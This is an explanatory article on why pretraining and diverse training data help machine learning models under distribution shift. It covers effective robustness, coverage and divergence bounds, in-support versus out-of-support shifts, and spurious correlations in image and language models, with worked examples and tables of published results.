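# Why pretraining and diverse data improve out-of-distribution generalization

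## What needs explaining about pretraining and distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Most models lose accuracy under such a shift. Pretraining, which means training a model on a large and varied collection of data before training it on the task at hand, often reduces that loss and is one of the few measures known to help. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Most techniques designed to make models robust did nothing against shifts that arise naturally in photographs, and training on larger and more diverse data was the main exception. But pretraining can help a model a great deal under one shift and not at all under another, and there are several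 competing explanations for why.

Suppose a park service trains a classifier to name the animal in a photo, using only photos taken during the day. New daytime photos from the same cameras are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same distribution as the task's training data, while photos taken at night are out-of-distribution (OOD). A domain is a group of inputs that share a source or style, so the day and night photos form two domains. Photos and sketches are also separate domains, as are scans from two different hospitals.

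A neural network classifier turns each photo into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer weighs them to produce a label. A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the label both in training and at test time, such as the outline of a deer's antlers. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. If most of the deer in the daytime photos stand on grass, a green background is a spurious feature. It raises accuracy on daytime photos but doesn't help with a night photo that has no green.

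A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and sees only the task's data. Two common ways to adapt a pretrained model are fine-tuning, which continues training all its weights on the task's data, and linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features and trains only a new last layer. In either case, "ID" refers to the task's training data, whatever the model saw earlier. If that data contains no night photos, a night photo is OOD even for a model whose pretraining included a million of them.

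### Robustness apart from accuracy

OOD accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness, because models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first. They propose measuring how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the level expected from its ID accuracy, which they call effective robustness.

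The expectation rests on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented with more than 3,000 trained models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many models on one dataset, varying the architecture, training algorithm and number of examples, then plotted each model's accuracy on an ID test set against its accuracy on an OOD test set. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be perfect, across 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes, and tested on a later replica of its test set. In experiments with smaller images, models moved along the same line when they were trained for longer, with different settings or on more data of the same kind.

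The line is straight only on a suitable scale. Raw accuracies bunch up near 100%, so Miller and colleagues pass them through the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. A least-squares fit to the models trained from scratch supplies a slope a and an intercept b, and then:

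predicted OOD accuracy = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b)

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

Some invented figures for the animal classifier show the calculation. Real studies fit the line to dozens of models; here two are enough.

| Model | Day accuracy (ID) | Night accuracy (OOD) | Night accuracy predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from scratch | 69.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
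| B, from scratch | 84.1% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |
| C, pretrained | 93.3% | 86.0% | 78.8% | 7.2 points |
| D, pretrained | 93.3% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 0.2 points |

On the probit scale, model A is at (0.5, 0) and model B is at (1, 0.4), so the line through them has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.4. Models C and D both have a probit ID accuracy of 1.5, so the line predicts a probit accuracy at night of 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.8, or 78.8%. Model D is 13.5 points more accurate at night than model B, but the line predicts almost all of that gain from D's daytime accuracy. Only model C has become more robust in the sense that needs explaining.

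Why should there be a line at all, and what could lift a pretrained model above it? Miller and colleagues answer with a deliberately simple model. The inputs of two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with means μ and −μ and spread σ. The shift multiplies the mean by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the mean a distance β in a random direction Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, a short calculation gives:

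Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how well the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. If training carried no information about Δ, that alignment is due to chance and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so in high dimensions all the models lie close to the line. Pretraining data can contain such information, and a model that has learned it may lie above the line. Real photographs are not Gaussian, but the calculation suggests that extra data help with a shift, beyond their effect on ID accuracy, when they contain information about that particular shift.

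Effective robustness means little where the line relating ID to OOD accuracy fits badly. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the OOD test comes from an unseen hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% OOD. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher ID accuracy do worse OOD. A model can also gain effective robustness while its accuracy falls on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also report how much a technique changes OOD accuracy.

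### An uneven benefit

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) state the puzzle most clearly in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured how far above it 55 other models lay that had been pretrained on various datasets and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used two shifted test sets. ImageNet Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 is the replica mentioned above, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by following the original collection process as closely as they could.

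On the sketches, some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2 none did; the best of the 55 lay 1.80 percentage points above the line. The largest had a billion parameters and had pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, so they did not lack scale. They also had room to improve, since classifiers lost between 11 and 14 points on ImageNet-V2 when it was introduced. Recht and colleagues, who introduced the test set, suspected that its images were slightly "harder" than the originals, and more pretraining data may not help with that kind of difficulty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a broader distinction, between shifts that bring new kinds of input and shifts that expose biases in the task's training data.

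The same unevenness appears beyond ImageNet. The iWildCam dataset resembles the park service's problem because its photos come from automatic wildlife cameras, and the OOD test uses cameras absent from the training set. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend on this dataset from models trained from scratch. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, reproduced both trends and found the pretrained models much more robust, though the from-scratch trend fits loosely (R² = 0.536), so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. On satellite images from later years, and on a re-collected test set for the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, fine-tuning an ImageNet model raised ID and OOD accuracy together and left the model on the same trend line as models trained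 from scratch. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles teach models to ignore viewpoint, which would help with an unfamiliar wildlife camera but do little for satellite images, since those are all taken from directly overhead.

All 55 pretrained models in the ImageNet comparison had been fine-tuned. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their accompanying text, can classify photos from written descriptions of the classes, without any training on the task. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP used this way loses about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, where most ImageNet models lose 12. The ceiling of 1.80 points therefore holds for pretrained models after fine-tuning, but it cannot be a ceiling on what pretraining provides. The models may have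 lost some robustness during fine-tuning on ImageNet.

### Four accounts

Four accounts of the benefit have support in theory and experiment, and each singles out a different quantity.

According to the coverage account, a pretrained model generalizes better when its training distribution covers the inputs that appear at test time. Coverage depends on the distribution's support (the set of inputs it can produce with non-negligible probability) and on how often it produces inputs like those in the test. For example, if the pretraining set includes night photos, a model tested on night photos has already trained on similar inputs.

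*Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) starts from the observation that nothing in a single training run favors accumulating features that don't improve performance on the training data, even if those features would be informative under a shifted distribution, such as images taken at night. The relevant quantity is the richness of the features, meaning how much information about the label a simple last layer can still extract from them after the distribution changes.

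The third account concerns contrastive pretraining, which teaches a model to give similar features to two augmentations of one image (such as random crops or recolorings) and different features to unrelated images. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) argue in *Connect, Not Collapse* that shared augmentations can link one domain to another. Their account relies on connectivity, which measures how likely two groups of images are to yield augmentations of the same original. It requires connectivity to be higher between groups that share a class or a domain (deer by day and deer by night, or deer by day and foxes by day) than between groups that share neither.

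*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning was 2 points better in-distribution and 7 points worse out-of-distribution. The paper attributes the out-of-distribution loss to how much fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features. Fine-tuning changes the features in directions present in the training data but leaves the other directions unchanged, until a single last layer no longer fits both.

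These four accounts can all hold at once because they address different stages of a model's development. Coverage concerns what the data contain. Feature richness and connectivity concern what the model learns from the data, and feature distortion concerns how much of it the model keeps. For example, a pretraining set may contain many night photos, and the model may learn from them a feature for body outline that works in any light. Fine-tuning on daytime photos can still change how that feature responds to daytime photos while leaving its response to night photos unchanged. The theory of Kumar and colleagues assumes that the earlier stages went well enough to produce good pretrained features, and they suggest that pretraining on data broad enough to cover both the ID and the OOD inputs is one way to get them.

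The accounts suggest different remedies when a pretrained model performs poorly under distribution shift. Poor coverage would require different pretraining data, while distortion would require a gentler way of adapting the existing model. Experiments that vary the pretraining data have not made the choice easy, because their results conflict on whether variety or quantity matters more.

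## Why does it help to have seen inputs like the test inputs?

The coverage account has the simplest mathematics of the four. It usually assumes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between training and test but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Moving from day photos to night photos is a covariate shift if people would give any particular photo the same label in either setting.

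Suppose an input x has probability p_train(x) in the training distribution and p_test(x) in the test distribution. The density ratio p_test(x) / p_train(x) measures how many times as frequent that input is at test time. Let C be the largest value of the ratio over all inputs, and let e(x) be the probability that the model mislabels x. Under covariate shift e(x) is the same in both settings, so:

test error = Σ p_test(x) · e(x)

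= Σ [p_test(x) / p_train(x)] · p_train(x) · e(x)

≤ C · Σ p_train(x) · e(x) = C · training error

"Training error" here means the error rate over the whole training distribution, not just on the photos the model trained on.

Suppose night photos make up 1% of the training data and 50% of the test data, and the classifier mislabels 1% of day photos and 30% of night photos. Its training error is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%, which looks excellent. Its test error is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%. Night photos are 50 times as frequent at test time, so C is 50 and the bound is 50 × 1.29% = 64.5%. The bound is far above the true error because it allows for the possibility that all the training errors fall on night photos. (Here that would require a night error of 129%, so the bound is looser than it needs to be.)

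Now suppose that night photos make up 10% of the training data and the average error is still 1.29%. C falls to 5 and the bound to 6.45%. The night error can be at most 12.9%, since anything higher would push the average above 1.29% even if the model made no mistakes by day. Only the frequencies in the training distribution have changed, not its support. A model that gets every night photo wrong loses ten points of training accuracy when they are 10% of the data, compared with one point when they are 1%, so training pushes the model much harder to correct the mistake.

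The training distribution in this argument can include pretraining data, as long as the model learns the task's labeling rule from that data. Captions that name the animal in a photo nearly meet that condition, but photos without text do not.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) applies a related idea to the outputs of language models. It uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pretrained model assigns to good responses. The paper shows that coverage determines whether further training can succeed, and whether Best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the best, can succeed. A model that produces a good response 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts to get one. Average loss during pretraining can be a poor guide to coverage, much as a training error of 1.29% is a poor guide to performance on night photos.

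### Outside the support

If the training data contain no night photos, the density ratio has a zero in its denominator and C is infinite. A better proof would not help, because two labeling rules that agree on every day photo and disagree on every night photo would produce identical training data, and no learner could tell which was correct. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) similarly points out that the training labeling rule is arbitrary outside the training support, so no amount of training data is enough to measure how far it differs from the rule at test time.

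Test inputs often fall outside the training support. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) note in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that two distributions become less likely to overlap as the number of input dimensions grows, and a photo has many thousands of pixels. Models still often work on such inputs. This is possible only if the labels of some inputs constrain the labels of others, which requires some structure in the labeling rule and in the model.

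### Covering directions instead of points

A straight line fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 can predict the output at 5, because two parameters determine the whole line. The prediction's accuracy depends on how precisely the data determine the slope. With many input dimensions, the model has a slope for each direction, and the data determine that slope well only if the training inputs vary enough in that direction.

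Let g be the mean squared size of the training inputs along one direction, and h the same quantity for the test inputs. With n training examples and label noise of variance σ², the estimated slope along that direction has a variance of roughly σ²/(n·g), which adds about σ²·h/(n·g) to the mean squared error at test time. The sum of h/g over all directions therefore replaces C, and it can be small even when the two distributions hardly overlap.

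Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, analyze linear regression when the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and the test inputs follow a Gaussian with the same spread, centered a distance a away. With n training examples, the excess test error grows in proportion to (a² + d)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. If d = 100 and a = 10, inputs at the center of the test distribution are e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as frequent at test time as in training, and the ratio has no upper limit farther out. But a² + d only doubles, from 100 without the shift to 200 with it. The guarantee requires a minimum number of examples, which rises from the order of d for small shifts to the order of d³ for large ones.

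In *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022) extended the linear analysis to pretraining and fine-tuning. In their setting, the pretraining examples follow the same labeling rule as the task, and the fine-tuning examples come from the test distribution. (The park service, by contrast, has only day photos for fine-tuning.) They proved that pretraining on O(N²) examples can match training on N examples from the test distribution, provided the pretraining inputs vary strongly in the directions in which the test inputs vary most.

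They checked this with simulated data in 200 dimensions, reversing the order of the k strongest directions in the pretraining data to make it less aligned with the test distribution. With k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on test-distribution data. With k = 10, it fell well short, but matched after fine-tuning on a small number of test-distribution examples. With k = 20, fine-tuning needed nearly as many test-distribution examples as training without pretraining.

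Pretraining and fine-tuning can also each supply information that the other lacks. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem in which the pretraining inputs barely vary in the direction that matters most at test time, but vary strongly in a second direction where the test inputs are less informative. To bring the excess error below a small number ε, pretraining alone needs at least on the order of 1/ε² examples, and training on the test distribution alone needs 1/ε^1.5. Using both takes only about 1/ε of each, apart from logarithmic factors. The same reasoning extends to pretraining on many tasks, which together need to span the directions that a later task depends on.

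Ge and colleagues proved a result that extends beyond linear models. It applies to a broad class of well-specified models, meaning models that can represent the true labeling rule exactly. For these models, maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable, is optimal up to a constant factor using only data from the training distribution. The proof doesn't need a bounded density ratio. It is instead based on a quantity that measures how precisely the training data determine the parameters relative to how much the test predictions depend on them. In linear regression, this quantity reduces to the sum of h/g.

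A misspecified model loses this protection, so it again needs training data that covers the test inputs. Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the model is a straight line. The best line for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is y = x − 1/6, which predicts about 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. More data from the same interval will only bring the model closer to that line. Ge and colleagues showed that weighting each training example by the ratio of test density to training density can repair maximum likelihood in some misspecified cases, but their guarantee for the weighted method requires this ratio to be bounded.

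Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified, as the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that the training data determine the model's parameters, and the paper leaves removing that assumption to future work. A large neural network can usually fit its training data in many ways that give different predictions on other inputs, so the flexibility that helps make it well-specified also makes it harder for the data to determine its parameters.

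### Covering factors instead of combinations

Another kind of structure lets a model handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) study additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each function can be arbitrarily nonlinear but depends on only one part of the input. They prove that such models can extrapolate when the distribution of each part barely shifts, even if the parts occur in very different combinations at test time. They also point out that without assumptions of this sort, even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee outside the training support.

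Consider a grid of 10 shapes and 10 colors, in which each of the 100 cells has a score equal to a shape value plus a color value. A learner that knows the scores of all ten red shapes and of circles in all ten colors has 19 cells, because the red circle belongs to both groups. It can work out every other cell:

score(square, blue) = score(square, red) + score(circle, blue) − score(circle, red)

There are 20 unknown values, but adding a constant to every shape value and subtracting it from every color value changes no score. That leaves 19 quantities to determine, so 19 is also the minimum number of examples. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) finds a similar count in a more general setting, where the number of examples needed can grow with the sum of the two factors' sizes instead of their product.

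The 19 cells must also link all the shapes and colors together. Suppose the training data contain the first five shapes in the first five colors, and the other five shapes in the other five colors. Every shape and every color appears, and the learner has 50 cells instead of 19, but it can't determine any of the remaining 50. Raising the values of the first five shapes and lowering those of the first five colors by the same amount leaves the training scores unchanged but changes every other score. A condition in Dong and Ma's theorem serves a similar purpose. It requires the covariance of the features to be well-conditioned, which excludes features so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects, such as animal and background when all the deer in the training set stand on grass and all the foxes stand on snow.

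Additivity is a strong assumption, as *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) points out. It rules out interactions, such as two drugs that have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that a learner can sometimes recover interactions from data in which only one factor is active at a time. Their model adds a term of the form g(β·x + noise), where g is a nonlinear function and β·x is a weighted sum of the factors. Because the noise enters before g, it moves the argument of g beyond the values that single factors could reach without it. For example, if each drug alone takes the sum from 0 to 1, random variation between patients can reveal how g behaves near 2, where the two drugs together would take the sum.

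For this to work, the model has to learn the whole distribution of outcomes for each input, not only the average, and the interaction term must rise or fall steadily with the noise. Under these and some further conditions, Šola and colleagues proved that single-factor data determine the outcomes for all combinations within the ranges observed. The result does not hold for the classical version of the model, in which the noise is added after g. Nothing guarantees that image classifiers have either structure, so experiments are needed to find out whether they can handle unseen combinations of class and style.

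### Covering inputs without their labels

Much pretraining data contain inputs like those in the test but no labels for the task. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that separates what unlabeled inputs can reveal from what they can't. For any classifier h in a chosen class of classifiers, and leaving out a term for sampling error:

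test error(h) ≤ training error(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the training and test input distributions differ, relative to this class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of test inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs. A learner can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training error and test error that a single classifier in the class can achieve.

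The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on test inputs. That rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree on training inputs. The rate on training inputs is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the training and test errors of h* add up to λ. The proof does not assume covariate shift, because λ accounts for any change in the labeling rule.

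This bound stays finite outside the training support, unlike the density-ratio bound, but it is much less sensitive to coverage. The table applies both bounds to the animal classifier, with half of the test photos taken at night and the training error held at 1.29%. This assumes that day photos look the same in training and test, as do night photos, and that the class contains two classifiers that disagree on every night photo but agree on every day photo.

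| Night share of training data | C | Density-ratio bound | Ben-David bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | none | 51.3% + λ |
| 1% | 50 | 64.5% | 50.3% + λ |
| 10% | 5 | 6.45% | 41.3% + λ |
| 50% | 1 | 1.29% | 1.29% + λ |

Going from 1% to 10% night photos cuts the density-ratio bound by a factor of ten but lowers the divergence bound by only nine points. Broad pretraining data often contains many inputs similar to those in a given test set, but its divergence from that test set is still large because it contains so much else. Wu and colleagues call bounds with an added divergence term very pessimistic, because they describe only the worst case. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which a standard distance measure is larger for a pair of distributions where the training data fully covers the test data than for a pair with a substantial gap in coverage.

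A learner can't measure the joint error λ without labels from the test distribution. When λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both distributions. Johansson and colleagues show why this matters with points in a square, labeled 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Training points come only from the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and test points only from the other two. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is correct everywhere. One that uses the horizontal coordinate and predicts 1 on the left is correct on every training point and wrong on every test point. Both classifiers have zero training error, and both have zero divergence because the training and test points have the same distribution along either coordinate alone. But λ is 0 for the vertical coordinate and 1 for the horizontal.

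An example is a classifier trained on photos of deer on grass and foxes on snow, then tested on deer on snow and foxes on grass. Body shape is the vertical coordinate and background is the horizontal one. Adding unlabeled photos of the new combinations would show that they exist, but not whether body shape or background determines the label.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can get around this in general. In their simplest construction, training and test inputs alternate along a line, like odd and even numbers, so a classifier that divides the line at a single threshold splits both distributions in almost the same proportions. Every training point has the label 0. The test points might all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and covariate shift holds either way, because no point occurs in both sets. Whatever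 the learner predicts, its error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however many labeled training points and unlabeled test points it has.

Reweighting the labeled examples to resemble the test inputs doesn't solve the problem either. The same paper describes two tasks with identical labeled training data and identical unlabeled test inputs, but opposite test labels. Reweighting reduces the test error from 100% to nearly zero on one task, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% on the other, where covariate shift does not hold.

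These are worst-case results, and the labels of real photographs rarely flip from one input to its nearest neighbor. Unlabeled pretraining data can still help, but only if some further assumption holds about how labels relate to inputs, for example that two crops of the same photo show the same animal.

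## Why does pretraining help with new kinds of input but not with biased data?

Fine-tuning data may be biased or may lack the inputs that appear at test time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out exactly what remains of pretraining after fine-tuning in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They drew from this the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct for biases within that data.

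### A theorem about initial weights

Logistic regression gives an input x the score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and predicts the class y = +1 if the score is positive and y = −1 if it is negative. Training minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^(−y·(w·x))) over the training examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum and that the training inputs all lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full input space. With a suitable learning rate, training then converges to:

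trained weights = w* + the part of the initial weights orthogonal to the training inputs

The term w* lies inside the subspace and depends only on the task's training data. Pretraining affects the result only through the second term.

The proof uses the fact that each training example contributes a multiple of its own input x to the gradient. Every update therefore stays inside the subspace and leaves the orthogonal part of the initial weights unchanged. Inside the subspace, the loss curves upward in every direction, so it has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

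For example, suppose two features describe each of the park service's photos. The first measures how deer-like the animal's outline is. The second measures the spacing of its eyes when they glow in the camera's flash, and it is always 0 by day because the flash doesn't fire. The training set has eight day photos. Of the four with an outline value of 1, three show a deer and one shows a fox. Of the four with an outline value of −1, three show a fox and one shows a deer. With deer as class +1, the loss is 6·log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + 2·log(1 + e^(w₁)). It is smallest when e^(w₁) = 3, so w₁ ≈ 1.10. The second weight doesn't appear in the loss.

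The table compares two starting points on two test photos of a deer, both with a misleading outline value of −1. The daytime photo has the features (−1, 0), and the nighttime photo has the features (−1, 2).

| Starting point | Initial weights | Trained weights | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.3, −0.2) | (1.10, −0.2) | −1.10 (fox) | −1.50 (fox) |
| Pretrained | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.10, 1.5) | −1.10 (fox) | 1.90 (deer) |

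The day photo lies inside the subspace, so both models make the same mistake, and different pretraining would not have changed it. The night photo lies partly outside the subspace, where the pretrained weight of 1.5 remains and corrects the answer. If the amount of green in the background were a third feature that varied among the day photos, its weight would also depend only on those photos, so pretraining could not make the model rely on it less.

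The theorem doesn't guarantee that the surviving weights are good. A pretrained second weight of −1.5 would give the night photo a score of −4.10, worse than the random start. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls, unlike a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

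### Shifts inside and outside the support

To test whether the rule holds for neural networks, the same researchers distinguished two kinds of distribution shift. A shift is in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the task's training distribution. Suppose 90% of the deer in the training photos stand on grass and the rest on snow, while 90% of the foxes stand on snow and the rest on grass. Reversing those percentages in the test photos is an in-support shift, because the training data already include all four combinations of animal and background. A shift is out-of-support if some test inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, such as when a model trained on day photos is tested on night photos.

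They built two shifts of each kind by altering ImageNet:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a color tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Label shift | 500 classes supply 20% of the images, the other 500 supply 80% | Proportions reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
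| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The baseline was a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained from scratch and tested at different points in training. The pretrained models were CLIP and a second vision transformer called AugReg. The researchers fine-tuned both in the standard way and in gentler ways, such as starting with linear probing, but no method produced much effective robustness on the in-support shifts.

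The two tint shifts are the most informative comparison because their test images have the same kind of random tint. Pretraining helped when tints were new to the model at test time, but not when the task's own data had taught the model to associate tints with classes.

Natural shifts usually mix both kinds. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photos from images in a shifted test set. Its output gives an estimate of how frequent each image is in ImageNet relative to the shifted set:

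p_train(x) / p_test(x) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(shifted set | x)] · [number of shifted images / number of ImageNet images]

The numbers are those in the classifier's training data. This ratio is the inverse of the density ratio in the coverage bound. The researchers split each of three shifted sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They put images with a ratio below 0.2, which are more than five times as frequent in the shifted set as in ImageNet, in the out-of-support split and the rest in the in-support split. They then measured the average effective robustness of the 55 pretrained models on each split.

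| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness, in-support | Effective robustness, out-of-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very low | Very low |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Low | High |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Low | High |

Out-of-support images also tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement. When the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images, the gap narrowed but remained large on Sketch and ImageNet-R.

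The evidence from natural shifts is weaker than the evidence from tints. Only 162 sketches passed as photos, so accuracy measured on them has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points. The ImageNet-V2 result also shows that pretraining doesn't always help on images in the out-of-support split. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2's images look so much like ImageNet's that extrapolation was not the main difficulty.

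Changing the pretraining data gives similar results. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on natural photos with ones trained on renditions. The choice of training data considerably changed effective robustness on Sketch and ImageNet-R, where the model trained on natural photos came much closer to an ordinary ImageNet model. The choice made almost no difference on test sets of natural photos.

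### Correcting the bias separately

If pretraining and methods for removing bias address different failures, they should correct different mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on WILDS-FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images taken from 2002 to 2012 for training and in 2016 and 2017 for testing. Models also tend to do worse on regions with few training images, so the benchmark uses worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the region where the model does worst.

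Starting from a pretrained CLIP model gave some effective robustness, although Miller and colleagues had found none from ImageNet pretraining. Retraining only the last layer of a from-scratch model on data that gave each group equal weight also gave some, and doing both gave the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and combining them corrected most of the errors that either one corrected alone. This fits the rule, although the last-layer retraining used validation images from outside the training distribution, so its benefit may not come entirely from removing bias.

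The researchers also built an artificial version in which every test image required both abilities. They gave 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images a class-specific tint, then tested on images with random tints and black borders. The corrections overlapped more in this version. Combining pretraining with unbiased training data gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness.

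A second follow-up experiment tested how much unbiased data a pretrained model needs. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A classifier for blond hair can therefore do well on average by using gender as a clue, while failing on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on the full dataset had little effective robustness, meaning that its worst-group accuracy was little higher than expected from its average accuracy.

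The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on just 64 images. Half were photos of women from CelebA, and the other half were copies in which an image-editing model had changed blond hair to brown or black, or other hair to blond. They discarded any edits outside the hair region, so hair color was nearly the only difference between the two classes. The resulting model had high average accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the fine-tuning images included no men. Models trained from scratch on such images were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy and did less well on men. A simpler set of 64 photos of women, half of them blond, also worked well, but not as well as the edited pairs.

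In practice, these results mean that the fine-tuning data for a pretrained model can be small and narrow, as long as relying on the wrong feature doesn't help the model fit them.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Language models seem to be an exception to the rule. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studies models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set, MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. The HANS test set includes pairs where it doesn't. For example, "The ranger who fed the fox saw the deer" doesn't imply "The fox saw the deer."

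| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MNLI (ID) | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, from scratch | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| ESIM, from scratch | None | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues report accuracy, not effective robustness. But the two models trained from scratch differ by ten points on MNLI and both score at chance on HANS, which suggests that the pretrained models' gains don't come only from higher in-distribution accuracy.

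The explanation was in the training set, whose 393,000 pairs included 727 counterexamples in which the second sentence used only words from the first but didn't follow from it. Tu and colleagues removed the pairs that most resembled these, in order of word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models did almost as badly on HANS as models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop.

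A few hundred counterexamples aren't always enough. On a second task, recognizing paraphrases, the training set contained 247 counterexamples to a similar clue. On a test set designed so that the clue fails, the model trained from scratch scored 40.6% and the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%. These counterexamples were harder to learn from. Models trained directly on nearly 12,000 examples of the same kind as the test quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the paraphrase test.

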